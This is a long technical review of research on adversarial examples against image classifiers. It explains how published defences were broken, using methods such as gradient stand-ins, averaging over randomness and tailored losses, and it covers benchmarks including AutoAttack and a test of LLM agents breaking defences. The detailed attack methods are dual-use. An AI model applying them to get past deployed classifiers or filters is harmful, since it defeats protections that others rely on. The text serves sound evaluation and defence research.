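Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a good detector would imply a surprisingly good classifier. Suppose that a system with a detector can cope with any change up to size ε, in the sense that it either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly. It also labels the original correctly. Then the following procedure gives a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes up to ε/2:

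1. Run the system on the input. If it accepts the input, use its label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts, and use the label of that image.

If the attacker has moved the image by no more than ε/2, the search range includes the original, so the search can find at least one image that the system accepts. Every image in that range is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the system correctly labels any image it accepts within that distance.

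The search would take far too long to run in practice. But Tramèr pointed out that researchers knew of no way to gain robustness by using slower computation, and that the amount of training data seemed to be the real limit. A claim about a detector therefore deserves as much suspicion as the equivalent claim about a classifier. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier with 90% at 4/255, but the best known classifier trained without extra data had about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, which none of the papers mentioned. The argument cannot show that a particular detector fails, since a breakthrough is always possible, but later tests did break many of the 14.

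### Seven defences with obfuscated gradients

In January 2018, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, announced its accepted papers. Three days later, as WIRED reported in *AI Has a Hallucination Problem That's Proving Tough to Fix* (2018), MIT first-year graduate student Anish Athalye put up a web page claiming to have broken seven of the new defences, including some from Google, Amazon and Stanford.

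Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set out the attacks. They examined nine accepted papers that argued for robustness to white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that they hid the direction an attack should take without removing the weakness. Defensive distillation had done much the same by accident. By the count of Athalye and colleagues, six of the seven fell completely and one fell in part:

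| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, rounds, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags images at unusual distances from their neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
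| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off neurons | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Substitutes the nearest image that a generator can make | Vanishing or exploding | Digits | 55% |

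These figures are for each defence alone, but some designers also combined theirs with adversarial training. The researchers who proposed local intrinsic dimensionality had argued that it was hard to evade, though they did not intend it as a defence.

### Shattered gradients and the differentiable stand-in

A shattered gradient is one that does not exist or points the wrong way, usually because the defence includes a step with no useful slope. For example, a defence might round every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. Values of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so a tiny change has no effect on the output and the slope is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except exactly on a boundary such as 0.55, where the output jumps and has no slope. Projected gradient descent therefore gets a gradient of zero and has no direction to follow.

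Athalye and colleagues get round this with a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the image through the defence and the classifier as usual, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Rounding changes values only slightly, so a suitable stand-in is the identity function, which leaves every value as it is and has a slope of 1. If g is the rounding and f is the classifier's loss, then

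∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the rounded image g(x)

The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image and uses it to adjust the unrounded one. Suppose the attacker follows the gradient by raising a value of 0.52, with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, or about 0.008. Four steps take the value to 0.528, 0.536, 0.544 and 0.551. The first three still round to 0.5, so the classifier's input doesn't change. The fourth crosses the boundary at 0.55, and the input jumps from 0.5 to 0.6, more than three times the change the attacker made.

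A colour value that starts at 0.50 cannot reach a rounding boundary within the attacker's budget, so rounding removes the attacker's change to it. But if the values are spread evenly, about 31% of them will cross a boundary and shift by 0.1. The average shift is then 0.031, the same as without rounding, so an attacker can still move a linear classifier's score about as far.

Rounding to fewer levels is one of the input transformations in the table. The strongest versions of that defence had a reported accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues used the identity function as a stand-in for rounding and for JPEG compression, and added averaging for the transformations that were also random. Their attack reduced the accuracy of even the strongest version to 0%, and the attacker could choose which wrong label the model gave every time.

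The stand-in need not be the identity function. Thermometer encoding turns 0.66 into 1111110000, with a one for each tenth that the value exceeds, and Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch from zero to one with a gradual slope. Their attack reduced the accuracy of a network with this encoding to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. When the designers added adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding, because the network had learned to resist the designers' weaker attack but not a stronger one.

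The stand-in's gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The attacker also has to keep the real defence in the forward pass and use the stand-in only in the backward pass. Using the stand-in in both directions was much less effective, and it did not work at all against PixelDefend.

### Random gradients and averaging

A defence that makes random choices gives a different gradient each time. If an attacker computes only one gradient, it may not work for the next set of random choices. The attacker can instead compute the gradient for many random draws at each step and follow the average, a method called expectation over transformation. This works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. Carlini and Wagner had used the same idea in their successful attack on dropout.

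One of the randomised defences enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then adds blank pixels around it at random to bring the width to 331. Its designers tried an attack that covered a small set of the possible sizes and positions, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used an attack that averaged over the random choices and reduced accuracy to zero, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

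Their result for the other randomised defence, stochastic activation pruning, was flawed. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explained that Carlini had rebuilt the defence without a step that averages the network's output over many random runs. Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps. Dhillon and Carlini then attacked the defended network using gradients from the plain network, with no neurons switched off, and cut its accuracy to 0.1%. The defence did fail, but for two years the published evidence against it was wrong. They could find the mistake only because both groups had released their code.

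### Vanishing or exploding gradients and the change of variables

Some defences clean up an image through many rounds of computation before classifying it. The backward pass multiplies the slopes from all the rounds together, which can make the result too small or too large for an attacker to use. If each slope is about 0.5, the product after 30 rounds is about a billionth, and if each is about 2, it is about a billion.

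The attacker can avoid the long computation with a change of variables, which means searching over a different set of numbers. Defense-GAN uses a generator h, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image of a digit. For each input, the defence searches for the z whose image h(z) is closest to the input and passes that image to the classifier. The attacker can skip this search by adjusting z directly, looking for an h(z) that resembles the original digit but gets the wrong label. The gradient then has to pass through the generator only once. If the defence's search were perfect, it would return h(z) unchanged, because the generator can already make that image.

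The attack always succeeded against this ideal version of Defense-GAN, with changes 1.46 times as large on average as an undefended network required. The real defence's search is imperfect and tended to move the attacker's image to a slightly different one, which spoiled the attack. Athalye and colleagues instead used a differentiable stand-in, which worked 45% of the time and left the 55% accuracy shown in the table. They also used a stand-in to break PixelDefend. The change of variables exposed a weakness in the idea behind Defense-GAN, but it did not break any of the seven defences as built.

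### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a defence is obfuscating gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps. An attack with many steps should be at least as good, so it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has more information.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image altogether.
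- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not raise the attack success rate.

The designers of several defences had published such results without recognising what they meant. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under adversarial examples transferred from another network. An attack on the strongest version of Defense-GAN had succeeded less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much it could change the input. Dhillon and Carlini found their repaired attack by following up the second sign, after transferred examples succeeded 70% of the time and the white-box attack less than 50%.

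A defence can obfuscate gradients without showing any of these signs, so their absence is weak evidence that the defence works. The other two of the nine defences were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower their reported results.

### Should the attacker know how the defence works?

Most of these attacks require the attacker to know what the defence is. The assumption that the attacker knows this comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Anyone can learn the design of a widely used cipher, and changing it is slow and expensive, but its users can replace a stolen key at once.

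Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied this to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They accepted that a defence may depend on a small secret if the secret is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows how the system draws them. A fixed list of random numbers added to a network's output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover the list by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

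Some designers of defences objected that real attackers know less than this. Meng and Chen (2017) made the fullest case in *MagNet*. They argued that any imperfect classifier has adversarial examples, so an attacker who knows everything can always find them. They proposed defending instead against an attacker who knows the classifier and that a defence is in place, but lacks the defence's weights. MagNet cleans images with autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. It picks one at random from a collection, much as a cipher uses one of many keys. Its accuracy was 0% against an attacker with full knowledge and 80% against one who could not predict the choice of autoencoder.

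Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, broke the defence on those terms. They trained 32 autoencoders and looked for changes that got past all of them. They set their copies to reject 1% of ordinary images, where the real defence would reject 0.1%, so an image that passed the copies was likely to pass the original. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on digits and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on digits and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Hiding the weights gave little protection because anyone who knew the design could train a good substitute.

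Other designers assumed an even weaker attacker. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, described a network that removes perturbations before classification. They acknowledged that their white-box attacker did not know about the denoiser. The network won first place in a defence competition at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, replied that a serious attacker would at least consider that a defence might be in place. They ran ordinary projected gradient descent on the denoiser and classifier together, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%.

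The objection still has some force. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that hiding a system's design can make attacks harder, because attackers must first work out what they are facing. But the designer cannot count on secrecy. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) points out that the code of many detectors is public, and that attackers may be able to infer or steal the rest. Sometimes attackers don't need to know a system's weights or design. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled closed commercial assistants without this knowledge, using images computed on public models.

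A few designers have followed Kerckhoffs more closely and built defences around a secret key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) assume that the attacker knows the system's architecture and training data and can observe its output for any input, but does not know the key. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector whose only secret is a fixed string of bits. In its test, the attacker knows everything else and treats the missing bits as random draws from a set of plausible distributions, much like the way Athalye and colleagues handled randomness.

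## How defences are tested, and how tested defences still failed, 2019–2026

If attackers know how a defence works, its designers have to test it against someone with that knowledge, which usually means attacking it themselves. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* sets out rules for doing this. The nine researchers who wrote it included Nicolas Papernot, who had proposed defensive distillation, and Nicholas Carlini, who had broken that defence.

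### The rules of 2019

Designers should first state a threat model precise enough for an experiment to disprove their claims. An attack must stay within that threat model to refute a claim. If designers claim their defence withstands changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an attack that uses some other measure may reveal a practical weakness, but it does not refute the claim.

Designers should then try to break their own defence with adaptive attacks. Running well-known attacks at their default settings is not enough, because other researchers tuned those attacks against earlier defences. Carlini and colleagues saw no justification for testing against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker in their study of ten detectors, but only to show that some detectors failed even then, and they regretted not saying so more clearly.

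These tests are hard to get right because robustness is a claim that no attack will work. A failed attack may mean that the defence is good, or that the attack contains a mistake. The checklist that Carlini and colleagues drew up is mostly a set of ways to tell the difference:

- Double the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds more often, it had not finished.
- Plot the attack success rate against the perturbation budget, and extend the plot until the attack always succeeds.
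- Try attacks that use no gradients, including one that sees only the model's final label, and adversarial examples transferred from a similar model.
- Try at least 10,000 random changes to each image.
- For a detector, report how many ordinary inputs it rejects at each setting.
- Count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.

The last item can change a result considerably. Suppose one attack fools a network on 40 of 100 images, and a second fools it on 35, including 15 that the first missed. A designer who reports only the stronger attack will report 60% robust accuracy, but an attacker who can try both will reduce it to 45%.

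Carlini and colleagues also asked designers to publish their code and trained models. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding the defences they examined in 2018 as attacking them.

The checklist's creators stressed that it guarantees nothing. A useless defence could pass every item, and one of the strongest known defences, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all.

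### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, designers had largely accepted the need to test defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the share tested this way had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from three leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them. At least three of the papers had no adaptive test, but most had tried one and done it incorrectly.

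One of the defences, k-winners-take-all, was meant to make gradients useless. After each layer of a network, it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are among the largest, so the output can change abruptly. The designers tested it against gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy. They reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version that also used adversarial training.

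The original evaluation had not included attacks that query the defended network directly. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss around some test images and found small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The slope at any one point was therefore a poor guide to where the loss increased, but comparing the loss across several plateaus revealed the overall trend. They estimated this overall slope at each step from 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, and took 100 steps. The attack requires about two million evaluations per image, but it reduced accuracy to 0.16%, lower than the same network would have had with adversarial training alone.

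A second defence, The Odds are Odd, detects adversarial images by how they respond to random noise. Let z_y be the network's score for the category it chose and z_i its score for another category. The detector adds noise to the image, measures how much the lead z_y − z_i shrinks on average, and rejects the image if the lead shrinks too much. Its designers tested it against standard attacks, including some that averaged over the noise, and reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

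Those attacks failed because they produced unusual leads. Projected gradient descent pushes the loss as high as it can, so the wrong category ends up with an enormous lead, which noise then cuts sharply. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so the wrong category barely wins and noise easily reverses the result. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
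|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 40 | 15 | 25 |
| Smallest change that works | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| Scores copied from an ordinary photograph | 10 | 9 | 1 |

The last row shows the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary photograph x* from another category and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x*)‖², the squared distance between the two sets of scores. An image with the scores of an ordinary cat photograph is labelled "cat" without suspiciously high confidence. This attack reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%. When it also averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to zero.

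The designers' attack averaged over the noise, as an attack on a random defence should, but it was wrong to maximise the loss. A higher loss made the network more confident in the wrong label, but it also made the image easier to detect, so even a perfect search for the highest loss could have failed.

Other defences among the thirteen failed for more ordinary reasons:

| Defence | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after the new attack | What the original test missed |
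|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | 5% | Unstable arithmetic was spoiling the gradients |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | The attacks took too few steps, and the steps were too short |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged finished adversarial examples instead of gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 30% | 11% | The attack tried to fool every detector when fooling one was enough |

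All four results are for CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the rest.

Breaking ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to disagree, took hardly any new thinking. Tripling the attack's step size reduced the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%. Taking 250 steps instead of 10 then lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different existing attack succeeded on the remaining images.

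Tramèr and colleagues built all their attacks from known techniques, and the attacks were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. They sent their results to all thirteen teams, and the twelve that replied agreed that the attacks worked. The researchers did not dismiss every idea behind the defences. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept 15% accuracy, and they thought its network was somewhat robust.

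### AutoAttack

Few research groups have the time or skill to design a new attack for every defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard test called AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that set their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget to search widely, and check progress at preset points in the run. If fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best image found so far.

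The first version uses the ordinary loss. The second uses one that Croce and Hein designed to avoid the trap that had made defensive distillation look strong, where very large scores produce gradients of zero:

loss = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Here z_y is the score of the correct category. If the scores are 10 for the correct category, 8 for the next and 5 for the third, the loss is −(10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the loss, so inflating a network's scores cannot hide its gradients. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets up to nine wrong categories in turn.

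The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, taken from recent papers. All but one had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

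Using several attacks mattered because each one sometimes failed badly. On one CIFAR-10 network, an attack using the ordinary loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while the same attack using the new loss reduced it to 0%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Square Attack usually did best.

### What RobustBench leaves out

AutoAttack became the basis of a public ranking, *RobustBench*. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) themselves run the tests on submitted models, using the same budget for every model in a ranking (8/255 for CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm). They exclude three kinds of defence because they know of no standard test that works reliably on them.

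The first exclusion covers models whose gradients are zero for most inputs, such as those that round colour values. To attack these models, an attacker needs either a slower, query-based search or a differentiable substitute chosen to suit the particular defence.

RobustBench also excludes models that make random choices. Averaging over these choices often helps an attacker, but *The Odds are Odd* showed that it may not be enough. The same image can also get different labels on different runs, so it is unclear what robust accuracy should mean.

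Finally, it excludes models that solve an optimisation problem for each input, as Defense-GAN does when it searches for the closest image its generator can make. Finding a gradient through such a search is very difficult or requires a great deal of computation.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these exclusions might bias the ranking, and promised to lift them if reliable tests became available. They preferred a narrower list to one where a weak defence could rank first because the standard attacks didn't work on that type of defence. The software warns when AutoAttack's result looks unreliable, and anyone may submit a better attack. A separate column gives each defence's lowest accuracy under any attack so far.

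### Standard tests or tailored attacks?

Croce and Hein argued that researchers could not tell good ideas from bad ones without an independent test, because even designers who tried to follow the 2019 rules made mistakes. A standard test also makes results comparable. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks on published defences, and Croce and colleagues reported that too few did.

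Tramèr and colleagues replied that no automatic tool could test every defence properly, because for any fixed attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. AutoAttack's evaluation had covered four of the thirteen defences they had tested, and it only partly broke two that they had broken completely. On one of these, k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of one version from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%, while the tailored attack reduced a similar version to 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to detectors. Tramèr's proof that a good detector implies a good classifier at half the perturbation budget gives a quick check on whether a claim about a detector is plausible, but it doesn't produce an attack.

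Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues accepted earlier attacks as a sanity check, so their positions are closer than they sound. A poor AutoAttack score can refute a claim of robustness, because anyone can run the adversarial examples through the model and see the wrong labels. A good score is weaker evidence, especially once designers know which four attacks they will face.

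Later tools try to automate more of the expert's work. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that first checks for signs of hidden gradients, for example by comparing the results of white-box and black-box attacks. The tool then attacks the model under several norms, since a model trained to resist one kind of change may be weak against another.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

One popular defence falls outside RobustBench's rules because it is random. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. Nie and colleagues used one to clean images before classification, in a method they called DiffPure, and described it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). DiffPure first mixes the input x with random noise n:

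x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The number a starts at 1 and falls as the model adds more noise. The model then removes the noise in dozens of small steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The designers hoped the attacker's perturbation would disappear along with the noise.

The amount of noise is a compromise because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content of the picture, as *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains.

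Adding random noise is not enough to stop an attack, even when the noise looks overwhelming, because random changes mostly cancel out while the attacker's aligned changes add up. In a linear classifier with weights of equal size, an aligned perturbation of 8 on each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values moves the score about 11 times as far as random noise with a typical size of 40. The denoising therefore has to remove a pattern that still strongly affects the classifier's score.

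Nie and colleagues attacked their own defence, DiffPure, with AutoAttack and several other methods, using a technique for computing gradients through the whole cleaning process. They reported a robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledged that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use and could not handle changes to an image's colours.

The gradients were the weak point of the test. Computing them exactly requires storing the results of every denoising step, which takes a lot of memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) also attributes the failure of automatic attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients and the defence's randomness. In 2023, Lee and Kim retested DiffPure with better gradients and measured its accuracy at 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) reported 45.83% after a further improvement to the attack. That was more than a third below the accuracy first reported for DiffPure, and less than two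 points above AutoAttack's result for the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained in 2017.

These retests did not show where the remaining robustness came from. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes it mainly to the randomness, not to the removal of the perturbation. If so, the defence depends on the attacker being unable to predict the noise, and the number of attempts the attacker gets matters a great deal.

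Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that the usual test submits each adversarial image only once. If each image fools the system on 30% of random draws, a test on many such images will record a robust accuracy of about 70%. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. This is a serious problem for a website that accepts repeated uploads, but it matters less if the attacker has only one chance or the system blocks resubmitted images.

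Wang and colleagues also criticised averaging gradients over all the random draws, because different draws can require conflicting changes and the average may then help with none of them. Their attack instead concentrates on the draws that are easiest to exploit.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, went further and disputed the idea behind the defence. The diffusion model is itself a neural network, and the attacker's gradient passes through it. They proved that a gradient attack in effect targets the diffusion model, making it produce "cleaned" images that are themselves adversarial. They attributed the earlier results to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random draw per image, and concluded that the defence collapses when a test corrects both problems.

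They also introduced an attack that makes low-frequency changes, which vary gradually across the image like a shift in lighting. Diffusion models remove fine grain well but tend to leave these broad changes in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 to 0.0%.

| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|
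| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | 71.29% | Size of each colour change |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | 51.13% | Size of each colour change |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | 45.83% | Size of each colour change |
| Low-frequency attack in *TARO*, 2026 | 0.0% | Similarity to the original as judged by a perceptual measure |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the low-frequency attack works under a different limit. Under the 2019 rules, it shows that DiffPure is of little use against an attacker who can make such changes, but it doesn't refute the original claim about small colour changes. DiffPure's weakness against this attack probably matters more to someone who runs a deployed system, since real attackers have no reason to respect a limit that researchers chose for convenience.

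*TARO* also proposes a new way to clean images with diffusion models, which kept substantially more accuracy under the low-frequency attack. The method also resisted adversarial examples transferred from DiffPure, although transferred examples are a fairly weak test. These results come from the method's own designers, as did the 71.29% figure in 2022.

### AI agents as attackers

Tailored attacks would be much easier to obtain if software could design them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents built on large language models could break published defences without human help. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images within a fixed limit. The attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

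To collect the defences, Carlini and colleagues searched 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and had public code. Most of the implementations would not run, even after a few hours' work on each. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers, to which they added 24 defences that two researchers had rewritten as exercises for a Google self-study course. The exercises use published ideas, but in short, tidy programs.

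The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Results for single models show that skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other:

| Model behind the agent | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty was getting old research code to work. The agents worked in four stages: run the defence correctly, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, then try one with many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it tried an attack. None of the models in the first round of tests could break any of the 16 defences written for an early version of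 TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have.

Even when an agent got as far as an attack, obfuscated gradients could defeat it. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that added up the pixel values, which gave no useful direction. In the last stage, it never correctly worked out how to get round a hidden gradient. Human experts had published methods for this in 2018, but giving the models the published attack on a defence did not help them much.

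The benchmark is limited as evidence about the defences themselves. Some implementations may be simplified or badly tuned, so breaking one does not prove that the original defence fails. A defence that an agent failed to break may still be insecure, since an expert might succeed.

The scores also date from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published later ones. AI agents have become much better at programming since then, so they could probably now score well above 37%. The first round of tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, designers could have an agent attack every defence before publishing it, and attackers could use one against any system whose code they can obtain.

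## Two kinds of defence that have held, and what they cost, 2017–2026

Two kinds of defence, adversarial training and certified defence, have survived the tests that defeated the others. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2017, its robust accuracy fell by only three percentage points. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit alters the answer, so no later attack within that limit can succeed. Both kinds take a great deal of computation, make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs, and give no assurance about changes outside the limit.

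### Training against the worst permitted change

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on average over the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead looked for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the attacker's change, x for an image and y for its true label. The attacker solves the maximisation inside the brackets, and the designer solves the minimisation outside them. If the maximum is small enough for a given image, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

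For a linear classifier, a simple formula gives the worst change, so the designer can train against it directly. There is no such shortcut for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images with their true labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image to raise the loss, for seven steps in the case of CIFAR-10.
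3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the true labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower it.

A slightly different network processes the next batch, so the attacker has to start again. Adversarial examples prepared in advance would soon be out of date.

Step 4 treats the altered images as fixed, although adjusting the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, the gradient at the worst image gives a direction for adjusting the weights that lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition strictly holds for a deep network attacked with PGD, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

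Most of the extra computation is in step 2. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured it in units of one forward pass, which computes the network's scores for an image. A backward pass that finds the slopes for the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic, so an ordinary training step takes 3 units. A PGD step takes 2, because its backward pass finds slopes only for the image. Their own method used ten PGD steps (20 units), a forward pass on the original image (1 unit) and a loss that compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images (6 units). The total is 27 units, nine times as much as an ordinary step. By the same count, the seven-step method of 2017 requires 17 units, nearly six times as much as ordinary training.

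Training against a one-step attack would take far less computation. But when the attack was allowed large perturbations, Mądry and colleagues found that the network learned to recognise only the narrow range of examples the attack produced, and had no resistance to PGD. Researchers are still trying to make one-step training reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) starts from a fast method that collapses in half its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and the networks averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The only better result in the paper's main comparison came from a multi-step method that took several times as much computation.

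Robustness also requires a larger network. A boundary that separates the training images may still cut through the box of permitted changes around some of them, and avoiding every box requires a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues applied adversarial training to very small networks, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks classified well after ordinary training.

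For CIFAR-10, they therefore made a standard network ten times wider. Ordinary training gave it 95.2% clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered that to 87.3% but gave 45.8% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. They did much better on handwritten digits, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% under their strongest attack, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They described the CIFAR-10 result as "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

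### From 46% to 75%

Larger networks helped, but they also needed more training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, and a robust network has to learn the right answer for all the small variations around each one. Researchers began to add synthetic images from generators such as diffusion models. By 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues had used them to reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and another group raised this to 71.07% with a better network design.

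Bartoldson and colleagues carried out more than 200 training runs to measure how much each ingredient contributed. They fitted the results with a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the network and the amount of data:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data set grow. E does not shrink, and it depends on how realistic the synthetic images are. E was 0.56 for images from one of the better generators, and the formula gives 0.48 for perfectly realistic ones.

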